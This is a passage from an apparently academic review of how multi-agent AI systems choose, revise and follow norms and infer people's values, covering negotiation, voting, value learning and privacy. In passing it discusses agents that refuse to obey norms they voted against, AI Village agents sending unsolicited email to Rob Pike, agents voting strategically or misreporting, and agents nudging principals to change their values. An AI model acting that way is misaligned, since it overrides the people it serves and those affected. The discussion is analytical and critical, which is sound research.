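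Montes and colleagues' paper is a proposal with no experiments, and it leaves the choice of procedure open. They accept that the agreed norms may conflict with some members' values. They also want agents to use their assessments to decide whether to obey a norm. That makes the agreement less secure, because the small sellers' agents could lose the vote and then refuse to pay.

### Putting oneself in a peer's place

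An agent in this scheme never has to work out what its peers want, because it reasons about norms and encounters other members' values only through their votes, arguments or offers. This avoids a lot of guesswork, but an agent that knows nothing about its peers can't tell which proposals they are likely to accept. Montes and colleagues say they left out a "value-enriched theory of mind", where theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend.

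In later work, Montes and colleagues supplied some of what was missing, first by building agents that watch a peer act, adopt its point of view and infer which beliefs would explain the action. They tested these agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate and can see everyone's cards except their own. Teams that reasoned about one another's beliefs consistently scored higher and communicated more efficiently than teams that didn't. But Hanabi players share the same goal, so the test provides little evidence about peers whose values conflict.

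They then combined this ability with the assessment of norms. An agent builds a model of the game that a set of norms creates, predicts how the players will act, and evaluates each possible outcome as it thinks a peer would:

alignment from a peer's perspective = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how well it serves the value in the peer's eyes).

The peer may define the value differently or have different information, and the agent can allow for both.

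In their example, Alice and Bob compete for fishing spots, some of which are better than others. With no rule, they may fight over a spot. Under a second arrangement, whoever reaches a spot first may fish there. Under a third, Alice announces a spot in advance and has the right to it if she goes there. Each cell below gives the alignment for Alice, followed by her estimate of the alignment for Bob.

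| Value | No rule | First to arrive | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

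Alice measures achievement by her own gains, but believes that Bob measures it by how his gains compare with hers. Announcing therefore scores 1 for her and −0.87 for him on achievement. Benevolence means avoiding fights and races, so announcing is ideal for both on that value. Since announcing has the highest total in both sets of scores, Alice would propose it and expect Bob to agree.

Alice's conclusion depends on Bob caring equally about all five values. If he cares about achievement over roughly 1.7 times as much as each of the others, he would prefer no rule. Alice would then have made an offer that suits her perfectly while sincerely but mistakenly believing that it was best for him too.

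The model also predicts the players' moves from their financial payoffs alone and uses values only to judge the results. If Bob really cared about avoiding fights, he might avoid them without a rule, and having no rule would look better than it does in the table. Montes and colleagues leave the influence of values on the players' choices to future work.

### Negotiating over a whole system

Scoring a proposal from both sides prepares agents to negotiate, but Montes and colleagues also leave the negotiation itself to future work. Murukannaiah and colleagues had sketched such a negotiation in 2020. Each offer would describe a complete system, including its norms. A stakeholder would assess how well the offer served their values, then accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer.

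They build on interest-based negotiation, which distinguishes what people ask for from what they are trying to achieve. In the marketplace, buyers may demand a fine for every late delivery when their aim is to know when a parcel will arrive. A norm that sellers must warn buyers of delays might satisfy them at much less cost to small sellers. A vote among the three original norms could not have produced this solution.

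The approach suits people whose demands conflict but whose values are similar, which is the case Murukannaiah and colleagues had in mind. It is less promising where the values conflict too. Bargaining also favours whoever would lose least without an agreement. In the model of the fishers, the existing rules stay in force if the talks fail, so a fisher who usually wins fights has little reason to compromise. Montes and colleagues acknowledge that the result will depend on how much power each party has.

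### A system that revises its own norms

Agents have revised norms together in a simple working program. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) observe that studies of how norms emerge usually concern conventions. They propose a framework for agents to create explicit norms, and the 2023 paper implements the framework's first stage.

1. An agent that meets a problem reports what it did, what happened and what it expected to happen.
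2. The report goes to a synthesiser, a special agent responsible for a group of ordinary ones. The synthesiser gives a learning program the current norms and a short record of events, and the program looks for a change that would solve the problem without creating conflicts with the other norms.
3. The other synthesisers check whether their own agents could still perform the action successfully under the new norms, and vote.
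4. If a majority approves, the proposal goes to an agent called the Oracle, which rejects anything on a list of unacceptable changes.

Morris-Martin and colleagues tested this in a simulated building, where eight agents explored two rooms. They planted faults in the norms and ran each of four experiments eight times.

| Change needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Drop a rule that penalises the first agent to enter a room | 6 of 8 |
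| Add a missing rule that records an agent as being in a room | 5 of 8 |
| Allow a room to exceed its capacity during a meeting | 8 of 8 |
| Drop the first rule and repair another at the same time | 8 of 8 |

The failures occurred because each synthesiser has information only about what happens to its own agents. If another synthesiser's agent acts next, the first synthesiser may be unable to determine what effect its own agent's action had. Morris-Martin and colleagues had to stop three runs by hand because the learning program never finished. Giving synthesisers complete records would avoid this problem, but doing so made revision much slower.

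These results show that agents' complaints can lead to sensible repairs while a system is running, but they are weaker evidence for collective choice. The experiments used only two synthesisers, so each "majority" was the single vote of the synthesiser that hadn't made the proposal. The agents also had no values to weigh. They obeyed every norm and assumed the norms were to blame when something went wrong.

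In the meeting experiment, the program sometimes proposed abolishing the capacity limit. Given the framework's order of steps, the other synthesiser must have approved this before the Oracle rejected it. This is unsurprising because a synthesiser checks only whether its agents can get into the room, and without a limit they always can. The designer's list of forbidden changes kept this safety rule in place. The researchers had also marked by hand which rules the program could revise. A designer therefore still decided which norms were open to change, even though the system was built to let agents direct the changes.

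### Keeping values and norms in line

A complaint about a blocked action is only one sign that norms need to change. Ajmeri and colleagues (2026) say that a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can follow both. They list several ways a system can fall out of equilibrium, mostly with examples from a pandemic.

| What conflicts | Example |
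|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite a religious objection |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone refuses to wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is compulsory for someone who opposes it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient's colleagues don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule remains after the pandemic |
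| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

An operator who only counted violations would notice the person without a mask and the passengers, but would see the person who gets vaccinated against their convictions as a success. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that distinguish people who accept a norm from people who fear the penalty. They suggest tracking patterns of violations, complaints, loss of trust and how fair people feel the enforcement is.

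Two processes would reduce the conflicts. In norm revision, the organisation identifies the norms causing trouble, generates alternatives, has members deliberate on them and puts the chosen one in force. In value reflection, members reconsider their own values. They may rank them differently, or realise that they cared about something all along.

Ajmeri and colleagues expect tipping points both in how values change norms and in how norms change values. If people lose confidence that an organisation can protect something they value, such as their security, they may abandon its norms in large numbers and force it to revise them. People may also adopt a norm so thoroughly that it changes what they value. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but if they change too fast, members can no longer coordinate.

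Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research programme and present no experiments. They don't give formulas for their measures or estimate where either tipping point lies. For now, their framework is useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong, including several that a system like the one with the rooms would miss.

Full equilibrium may not be desirable. Ajmeri and colleagues think that a system can work well close to it, and that some disobedience may help. If every member agreed with every norm, nobody would have a reason to point out that a norm had become harmful.

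### Following a norm and endorsing it

The difference between accepting a norm and merely complying with it is central to Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*. They treat norms as limits on acceptable action and values as quantities to maximise within those limits. An agent first rules out the unacceptable actions and then chooses the best of the rest:

chosen action = the acceptable action with the highest value.

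When no norm covers an action, whether it is acceptable depends on the default. If everything that no norm forbids is acceptable, the AI Village agents were free to write to Rob Pike, but if only actions that a norm permits or requires are acceptable, they needed a norm allowing it. Agents with the same values and written norms could therefore behave quite differently if their defaults differ.

An agent follows a norm when its behaviour complies, and endorses it when the norm is compatible with its values. Sileno and Zurek grade both. Following is hardest when the group forbids something that the agent's own rules require. For example, an agent with a duty to warn people of danger could not accept a ban on all unsolicited messages. For endorsement, they compare what a norm requires with the minimum the agent will accept for each of its values. An obligation is strongly acceptable if it meets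 every minimum, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise.

By these definitions, buyers' agents in the marketplace strongly endorse the strict fine. Small sellers' agents find it weakly acceptable, because it achieves enough reliability for them but far too little fairness. That label seems too generous, since a norm can be weakly acceptable to someone even if it violates the value they care about most and does well only on one they barely care about. Sileno and Zurek offer only a sketch, though, and a later version could give the values different weights.

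The distinction also gives members a goal beyond reaching a majority. Sileno and Zurek warn that majority mechanisms tend to suppress minorities. They draw on discourse ethics, which requires a group to consider the perspectives of those a policy would harm, and on care ethics, which requires it to protect the vulnerable. The marketplace could hear from small sellers before the vote and then exempt them from fines for their suppliers' delays. The sellers might endorse that norm, whereas they would comply with the strict fine only while someone enforced it.

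### Who may propose and who may vote

In the building with two rooms, any agent can report a problem, but only synthesisers write proposals and vote. Morris-Martin and colleagues contrast this with a design by Riveret and others, in which every agent proposes a norm based on its own experience, the most common proposal becomes a motion and all the agents vote on it. This is more democratic, but it requires every agent to be able to write norms.

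Some agents will be much better at finding norms than others. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* proves that finding norms that achieve a system's objective is NP-complete, like finding a social law. A firm with a lot of computing power could search thousands of possible norms for one that favours it and looks harmless, while its customers' agents could only vote on what it proposed. One remedy is for the operator to provide a shared service that searches for norms on any member's behalf, much as the synthesisers do.

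Giving each agent a vote also invites abuse in an open system, because a firm can create another thousand agents at little cost. Votes should therefore belong to principals, and the operator has to verify who they are. But the norms also affect many people who are not principals. Pike had no agent in the Village, so he would have had no say if ten agents had voted on whether to allow unsolicited email. Murukannaiah and colleagues want all stakeholders, including those who make no decisions once the system is running, to negotiate its specification. Nobody can invite every stranger an agent might email, so someone would have to represent them, or the system would need protections that its members can't vote away. The Oracle's list shows how to build such protections.

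It is also unclear what a member's vote commits them to. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe two competing views of consent, one that treats it as an inner choice and one that treats it as an act of communication that gives someone else a power. An agent that votes yes for a principal who has never heard of the norm performs only the act of communication, so the principal may be bound by the result but can hardly be said to have endorsed it.

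### Strategic voting

Suppose the small sellers' agents in the marketplace work out that the strict fine is about to win. If they all vote for the exception instead of their first choice, no fines, the exception wins by 60 to 40. They have misreported their preference, but the result is arguably better. In other cases misreporting leads to a worse result, and each of those cases favours agents that can predict how the rest will vote.

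Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-random voting rule with at least three possible winners either lets one voter decide or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. People often lack the information or patience to exploit this, but software agents may have both. Montes and colleagues gave Alice a theory of mind so that she could make offers Bob would accept, but it would also help her vote strategically against him.

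Ajmeri and colleagues ask for deliberation that is "robust to manipulation" but don't say how to achieve it. Limiting each vote to two options would help, since a voter then gains nothing by supporting the one they like less. But this gives power to whoever chooses the options and, if the group holds several votes in a row, to whoever orders the votes. Members could also lie before the vote. For example, a seller could exaggerate how often suppliers are late, which would make the strict fine look more unfair in everyone's simulation. Operators can check such claims against delivery records, which is easier than checking what somebody values.

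### Asking people to reconsider their values

A different worry about value reflection is whether a system should try to change what its members care about at all. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that without reflection, an organisation might have to keep adjusting its norms to suit passing or eccentric demands. People also change their minds for good reasons. A small seller who learns how much late medicines harm patients may come to care more about reliability, and telling the seller about that harm does the seller no wrong.

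However, their proposal starts reflection when an agent repeatedly fails to find a course of action that satisfies both its values and the norms. This happens mostly to the agents of people whom the norms don't suit. The lung patient's agent would keep suggesting that the patient think again about health and attendance, while the colleagues without masks, who have no such difficulty, would never get a reminder. An organisation that only tries to reduce its measured conflict has no reason to prefer changing the norm, because the figures improve just as much if the patient gives in.

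Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be transparent, to keep people involved, and to respect their autonomy and the variety of their values. They say an agent should ask its principal "when necessary". A stricter rule would be safer, under which an agent may tell its principal about a conflict and explain what others have at stake, but may change its record of the principal's values only if the principal agrees. Montes and colleagues come closer to this, since they give humans complete control over what the values mean. The organisation should also have to reconsider its norm whenever it asks a member to reconsider a value.

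Even with that protection, an agent may be wrong about the conflict. If it has misread how much the patient cares about attending in person, it will ask the patient to give up a preference the patient never had, and vote for the wrong norms in the meantime.

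## Whether agents and designers can learn what others value

Misreadings like the one about the lung patient affect the four approaches to different degrees. An agent that weighs other people's values needs to know what the people present value in that context. A designer needs to know how values are spread across a population, but doesn't need to be right about every member. An agent that reasons from its own values needs neither kind of knowledge, though it still has to estimate what others will do and learn the norms. Agents that choose norms together need to understand their own principals and know enough about the others to make offers they might accept.

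If value inference (estimating people's value preferences from what they do or say) turns out to be unreliable, considerate agents would be the worst affected.

### What a wrong weight costs

In Times Square, Gimli shared Frank and Harold's location only with Grace because Harold gave privacy a weight of 4. Suppose Gimli misjudges Harold and uses a weight of 1 instead. With *k* at 0.5, Ajmeri and colleagues' method then produces these figures for the total loss, the largest single loss and the combined score.

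| Share with | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Common friends | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Gimli therefore tells everyone, which Harold forbade. Harold loses 4 by his own measure, but Gimli calculates the loss as 1 and couldn't detect the mistake from its calculation.

Smaller errors may do no harm, since any estimate above 3 leads Gimli to the same choice as the true weight would. An estimate between 2 and 3 produces a tie between telling everyone and telling only Grace, and at 2 or below Gimli tells everyone. Gimli therefore needs only good grounds for thinking that Harold's weight is above 3.

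### Many motives behind one demand

The obvious way to estimate Harold's weight is to watch what he does. But people with different values can behave identically, as Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, show with the Ultimatum Game. Their simulated proposers each demand part of a sum of 1,000:

demand = *v* × the demand its values favour + (1 − *v*) × the demand the norm suggests.

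The weight *v* sets how much the proposer relies on its own values. Those values lead it towards an even split if it cares mostly about fairness, or a larger demand if it cares more about wealth. The proposer calculates the norm as the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted.

Suppose two proposers both demand 600. One's values favour 600, and it ignores the norm. The other's values favour 700, but it gives equal weight to a norm of 500. An observer can't tell them apart until the norm changes. If the norm rises to 600, the first still demands 600 but the second demands 650.

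Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used 5,950 demands and replies from earlier experiments to tune their simulated proposers to resemble people. The proposers' opening demands averaged 558, against 562 for people, but by the tenth round the proposers were demanding 647 and people 584. A profiling agent then tried more than 19,000 combinations of values and *v* on each proposer to find which best explained its demands. After only a few rounds, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. Even with many more rounds, the agent found a single best combination only about 60% of the time.

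Two ways of questioning the proposers helped. The profiling agent could play extra rounds as the respondent, accepting or rejecting demands to widen the range of norms the proposer experienced. Or it could ask a counterfactual question about a past round, such as "What would you demand next if your opponent had rejected that offer?"

| Method, after ten observed rounds | Cases with a single best answer | Extra interactions |
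|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | None |
| Extra rounds | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5% | 1.8 |

Counterfactual questions are much more efficient, but a real person may struggle to remember a particular round and imagine it going differently. Both methods work by showing how the proposer behaves in more varied circumstances. When the profiling agent could set the norm to any figure, the share of single answers rose to 97%.

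These results were obtained under generous conditions, with only two values and one norm, proposers that never made mistakes, and a profiling agent that knew the formula they used. An agent watching people would have to guess the formula as well as the values. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that, according to earlier work, an observer can conclude nothing definite about what someone wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how they decide.

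Still, an agent can often act well without resolving the ambiguity. If fifty different weights fit Harold's behaviour and all are above 3, Gimli can tell only Grace. If some are below 3, it has a reason to ask Harold.

### Learning one agent's values from its choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning the values of agents that make long sequences of choices. The method first learns what each value means in a given setting, and then how much each agent cares about it.

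In their running example, a driver can take a short, congested route through the city or a slightly slower highway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, and so takes the highway. An observer can infer from this choice only that the driver gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, not that the driver puts sustainability first.

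To learn what the values mean, the method uses experts' comparisons of pairs of routes, one value at a time. The experts also indicate how much better one route is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

degree = e^(score of this route) ÷ (e^(score of this route) + e^(score of the other)).

For efficiency, the city route would get a degree of 0.57 against the highway. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these degrees. Knowing only which route is better for each value wouldn't show whether a gain in efficiency makes up for a loss in sustainability.

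The second stage estimates an agent's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the aims that would explain it.

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work out how an agent with those weights would behave.
3. Compare how often it would take each action in each situation with how often the real agent does.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

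Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk to themselves). In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network.

For the firefighters, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones and correctly predicted, more than 99% of the time, which of two random action sequences an agent would prefer. For the drivers, the method reproduced every route, apart from ties, but sometimes got the weights badly wrong.

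| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver does not care about sustainability, but the method gave it a weight of 0.15. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time often behaves like one who wants to save fuel. The learned weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random routes.

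Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a driver takes fast roads to save fuel. The error doesn't matter if the agent only has to predict the driver's route. But if it is planning a shared trip, it would make a passenger accept a slower journey to save fuel, which the driver doesn't care about. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood someone's values. The error could also make the predictions wrong if the city introduced electric cars and fast roads no longer saved fuel.

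The tests also gave the method better data than it would get in practice. It had 7,000 to 10,000 expert comparisons for each value, and it learned from each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its journeys. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume everyone agrees on what the values mean and that an agent's weights are the same everywhere. But a driver may generally care most about speed and still prefer to limit pollution in crowded neighbourhoods. A single set of weights would misrepresent this driver both in those neighbourhoods and elsewhere, which is a serious problem for an agent that needs to know what people value in a particular situation. Learning weights that vary with context is future work.

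### Learning the values of a whole society

A designer needs less detail about each person but has to cover many more people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that sorts a society into groups with similar values. Each agent compares pairs of action sequences and reports which better serves each value and which it prefers overall.

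The algorithm assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict that agent's preferences, then adjusts the groups' weights and the shared meaning of each value to fit the agents better, and repeats. It also learns how an agent with each group's weights would act, and the society's members compare examples of that behaviour. Without this feedback, weights that fit the original examples may fit badly once agents start acting on them.

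The researchers tried it on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation and on a simulation of a car that has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumps (comfort).

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted correctly | 96.8% | 90.8% |
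| Judgements about each value predicted correctly | Professionalism 96.7%, proximity 95.1% | Achievement 88.6%, safety 88.3%, comfort 74.8% |

A leading earlier algorithm predicted 92.2% of the overall preferences in the firefighter case and 89.0% in the car case, so the improvement is clear in the first and small in the second. The car results again show that an algorithm can predict preferences well while estimating a value poorly, since the new algorithm got over 90% of agents' preferences right but was wrong about comfort a quarter of the time.

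This is encouraging for a designer, because a handful of groups describes most of what the agents want, and the designer can see how many agents belong to each. But the 90.8% is an average over agents, and it can be high even if the groups don't fit one agent at all. If the algorithm predicted 95% of the preferences of 27 agents and 30% of the last one's, the average would still be 92.7%. The passer-by who is hiding from a former partner could easily be that last agent. A designer should look at the worst-represented members as well as the average, which would be easy to do with the algorithm's own data.

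All the agents in these tests were simulated. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have used a related method on real data, but only for one-off choices. They also say that the algorithm must work with fewer comparisons before it could be practical. Few people would make as many comparisons to help a marketplace write its rules as the simulated agents did. Each agent started with 100 for each value and 100 for its overall preferences, then made more during training.

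### Agents that give their reasons

An agent can explain why it acted so that others don't have to guess. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, give the example of Bella, who comes to the office without a mask. She could give her colleague Alice two reasons, that the risk of infection there is low and that masks give her eczema. Because they both care about health, the low risk is enough to justify her choice, and she can keep the eczema private.

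Their framework, Exanna, automates this. An agent learns rules such as "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask", and gives a rule's conditions as the reason for its action, leaving out private facts that relate to neither its own values nor the observer's. The observer adds the facts it receives to its own beliefs and works out what it would have done. It accepts the reason if its answer matches what the agent did.

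Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents meeting in homes, offices, a hospital and other places during a pandemic. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. In one society the agents used Exanna, in another they shared every relevant fact, and in a third they shared their rules in full.

| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
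| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private facts kept back | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |

Social experience combines an agent's own payoff with the approval or disapproval of others. Exanna agents had only slightly more of their reasons accepted, but they achieved this while revealing less. This is partly because they learned to give way, acting against their own goals somewhat more often than the agents that shared rules, especially after others had rejected their reasons.

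Disclosure works best for correcting beliefs. If Little John had told Robin Hood that Peter was poor, Robin Hood might not have condemned the gift. Disclosure helps less with values, because an Exanna agent must already know what the observer values to choose which facts to give. Exanna's disclosure therefore depends on value inference, although agents in the simulation could see one another's type.

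Reasons chosen to suit the listener can also mislead. Alice's agent might conclude from Bella's explanation that Bella would wear a mask if infections rose, but her eczema might stop her. The explanation was true and protected her privacy, but it is poor evidence of what she will do next. An agent also explains itself only to those it meets, and only after it has acted. Rob Pike, for example, had no occasion to explain what he thought of unsolicited email until he received one.

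When people can speak beforehand, a plain instruction is usually better than either method. Harold had told Frank not to share his location publicly, and an agent that treated this as strong evidence of how heavily Harold weighs privacy would have avoided the error in Times Square.

### Learning what a community expects

An agent that relies on its own values and the norms can skip most of the work of learning what others value, but only if it knows the norms. Communities often don't write them down, and many punish violations with silence. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can work out a hidden norm in such a community.

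A newcomer agent running on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions. Two stronger agents would share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a rule it had not been told. Otherwise they replied "No response." Seeing their reasoning improved the newcomer's answers. The experiment used 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a check mark or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal", so that the newcomer couldn't rely on what it had learned in training.

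A record of its last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to follow the rule, even with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues added a separate component to revise the newcomer's messages. The simplest version rewrote each message to resemble those of the other agents, and it followed the rule about 61% of the time. Versions that first tried to state the rule, or to reason about what the other agents believed, followed it less often on average. The components followed rules about adding a symbol or a fixed phrase 61% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time.

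The more revealing test added harmless habits that the community didn't require, such as one established agent writing everything in lower case. The components that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the component inferred that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

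Children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but they copy less when copying has a downside. To give copying a downside, the experiment limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The components still copied the habits, so the newcomer ran out of room for the answer and the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models tested in the component, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half.

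The Ultimatum Game problem also arises in groups, where the newcomer sees several behaviours together and can't tell which of them matters. Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents need to ask whether the group would have punished a message without a particular behaviour. The newcomer could find out by dropping the behaviours one at a time. If exactly one of four is the rule, this takes at most three tries and at most one refusal. Such experiments do little harm in a debate, but they would be reckless where breaking a norm hurts someone.

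The study probably understates how well agents would do with ordinary norms. Its rules serve no purpose, so an agent couldn't guess them from what it knows about people's values. In a library, by contrast, an agent that knows readers want quiet can guess much of how to behave. The detailed results also come from fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. But the problem disappears when a designer publishes the norms, which is a practical reason to publish them.

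### When people misreport their values

None of these studies tests what happens when people lie. The simulated drivers and firefighters answer truthfully, and Exanna's observers believe every reason they hear. But people who know that an agent acts on its estimate of their values have a motive to influence that estimate, as Harold does when he exaggerates how much he cares about privacy.

One reply is to rely on behaviour, because it is harder to fake. A driver who falsely claims to care about sustainability would have to spend time on slower roads to keep up the pretence. This works only when the effort of pretending outweighs the benefit, and when the behaviour is good evidence of what someone values. The second condition failed for the driver in Shanghai, who got credit for caring about fuel without trying to earn it.

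Another option is to give everyone the same total weight to divide among their values, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do for mathematical convenience. Harold could then exaggerate one value only by playing down the others. His lie would still work in Times Square. Suppose he really gives each of the four values a weight of 0.25, but claims 0.57 for privacy and 0.14 for each of the others. If Frank's weights are also scaled to add up to 1 and *k* is 0.5, Gimli would tell only Grace, whereas it would have told everyone if Harold had been honest. The lie does Harold no harm there because privacy is the only one of his values at stake. But if Gimli keeps the claim on record, it will give his pleasure too little weight when it helps the two of them choose a restaurant. A fixed total therefore discourages lying among people who meet often, but does little to discourage it among strangers.

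Designers are less exposed to individual liars but more exposed to organised ones. If 1,000 people report a weight for privacy and one of them says 4 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.003. But an algorithm that groups respondents with similar values would probably give a firm's thousand coordinated agents a group of their own, and the designer might then write norms to suit that group. Checking that each respondent is a separate principal matters as much here as it does in voting.

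An agent that relies only on its own values does not estimate other people's values, so it has no such estimate that could be corrupted. It can still be deceived about what they will do. For example, a partner might cooperate for twenty rounds to build a good record, then cheat when the stakes are high.

### The privacy cost of knowing people's values

To respect Harold's wish for privacy, Gimli needs a profile of him. The data behind such a profile can reveal far more than his values. A record of someone's routes, for instance, shows where they live, where they work and which clinics they visit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the data their method uses may be sensitive and need privacy guarantees, but the method doesn't include any. The profile could also help anyone who wants to manipulate Harold, since it lists what he cares about most.

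Learning what others value poses the greatest risk to the people who most need consideration. An agent could protect the woman in Charlie's photograph by learning that she is in hiding, but a record of that fact would endanger her. This is another reason to prefer a rule that blurs everyone's face.

Designers can often learn enough from an anonymous survey without profiling individuals. This gives norms an advantage wherever one rule suits nearly everyone.

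Considerate agents can reduce the burden by collecting less information, for example by asking a few counterfactual questions instead of playing many extra rounds. They can also disclose less, as Exanna agents do, though Tzeng and colleagues note that their model doesn't yet include the harm from losing privacy, which differs greatly between revealing a hobby and revealing a medical condition.

A more thorough solution would be for Harold's own agent to keep his profile and answer only the question at hand. Gimli would ask whether it may share his location with Frank's friends, and Harold's agent would say yes or no. An agent could still learn a lot about Harold from his answers by asking about many different situations, as the profiling agent did. But the ambiguity of behaviour would protect him if the answers were few and similar, because they would fit many different sets of values. The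 drawback is that Gimli can't tell from a bare "no" how strongly Harold feels, so it can't weigh his objection against what Frank wants and has to either obey it or overrule it.

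## Whose values prevail when people disagree

Even if Gimli knew exactly how strongly Harold felt, it would still have to decide whether Harold's privacy outweighs Frank's fun, and learning more about either person wouldn't settle that.

Every approach has to combine conflicting values, but they do so at different times. A designer does it once for everyone, when writing the norms, and so has to commit to an answer before knowing exactly who will be affected. A considerate agent does it in each encounter, so it can respond to the particular people involved but has to find out what they want. Agents that choose norms together do it whenever they vote. An agent that follows only its own values has in effect done it already, because those values determine how much other people count.

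### Ten people and their photographs

Suppose agents photograph the ten members of a club, one person per picture. Eight members like having their photos online. They each gain 3 if agents share photos freely but only 1 if agents ask permission first, because the requests are a nuisance. The other two each lose 3 if agents share freely and gain 1 if agents ask.

| Practice | Each of the eight | Each of the two | Total | Minimum |
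|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share freely | 3 | −3 | 18 | −3 |
| Always ask | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ask only the two | 3 | 1 | 26 | 1 |

If the club must treat everyone alike, free sharing has the higher utilitarian sum, but asking everyone is better under maximin. Asking only the two is better than either because it leaves nobody worse off.

A considerate agent aims for that result, but it has to work out who the two are. Let *c* be the cost of learning about one person, and let *e* be the probability that the agent misses each of the two. Someone it misses gets −3 instead of 1, a loss of 4, so

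expected total = 26 − 10*c* − 8*e*.

Case-by-case reasoning therefore beats free sharing when 10*c* + 8*e* is below 8. If *c* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.25, case-by-case reasoning gives a total of 22, compared with 18 for free sharing. If both are 0.5, case-by-case reasoning gives only 17, and the club would do better with free sharing, even though that rule ignores everyone's feelings.

The expected total doesn't show who bears the losses from mistakes. When *e* is 0.25 and the errors are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two ends up with −3. Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off might prefer always asking, even though the total would fall from 22 to 10.

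The formula also leaves out the opposite mistake of asking one of the eight needlessly. Each such mistake lowers the total by 2, so if it happens to each of them with probability *f*, the total falls by a further 16*f*. An agent would never miss anyone if it asked everybody, but the simplest cautious rule already requires that, so the effort of learning about the ten people would be wasted.

Agents that remember what they learn don't have to learn it again at each encounter. If the same ten people meet often, *c* hardly matters and the outcome depends almost entirely on accuracy. But these agents will also repeat their errors, so the same person may get the −3 every time.

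### Letting people register an objection

A designer can get the same result without anyone modelling the members' values. The norm could let agents share freely but require them to ask anyone on an opt-out register. If the two sign up, at a loss of *r* each, the total is 26 − 2*r*, which beats case-by-case reasoning when 2*r* is below 10*c* + 8*e*.

The register takes little effort because only the people who object have to do anything, whereas an agent has to investigate all ten. It also removes the motive to exaggerate that Harold had in Times Square, because any of the eight who signed up falsely would get 1 instead of 3.

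Some people won't hear about the register, though, or will forget to sign up, and they get the −3 just as if an agent had misjudged them. The designer could reverse the default, so that agents ask everyone except those who have registered as happy to share. Eight people then have to sign up, and the total is 26 − 8*r*. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 22, compared with 25 for the opt-out register, but anyone who forgets to sign up under the reversed default still gets 1. The better default depends on how likely the two are to sign up and how much the designer cares about the worst outcome.

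Agents also need to recognise the people on the register. This is easy in a club, but recognising passers-by would require face recognition and a database of faces. The woman hiding from her former partner would be unlikely to want her face in that database.

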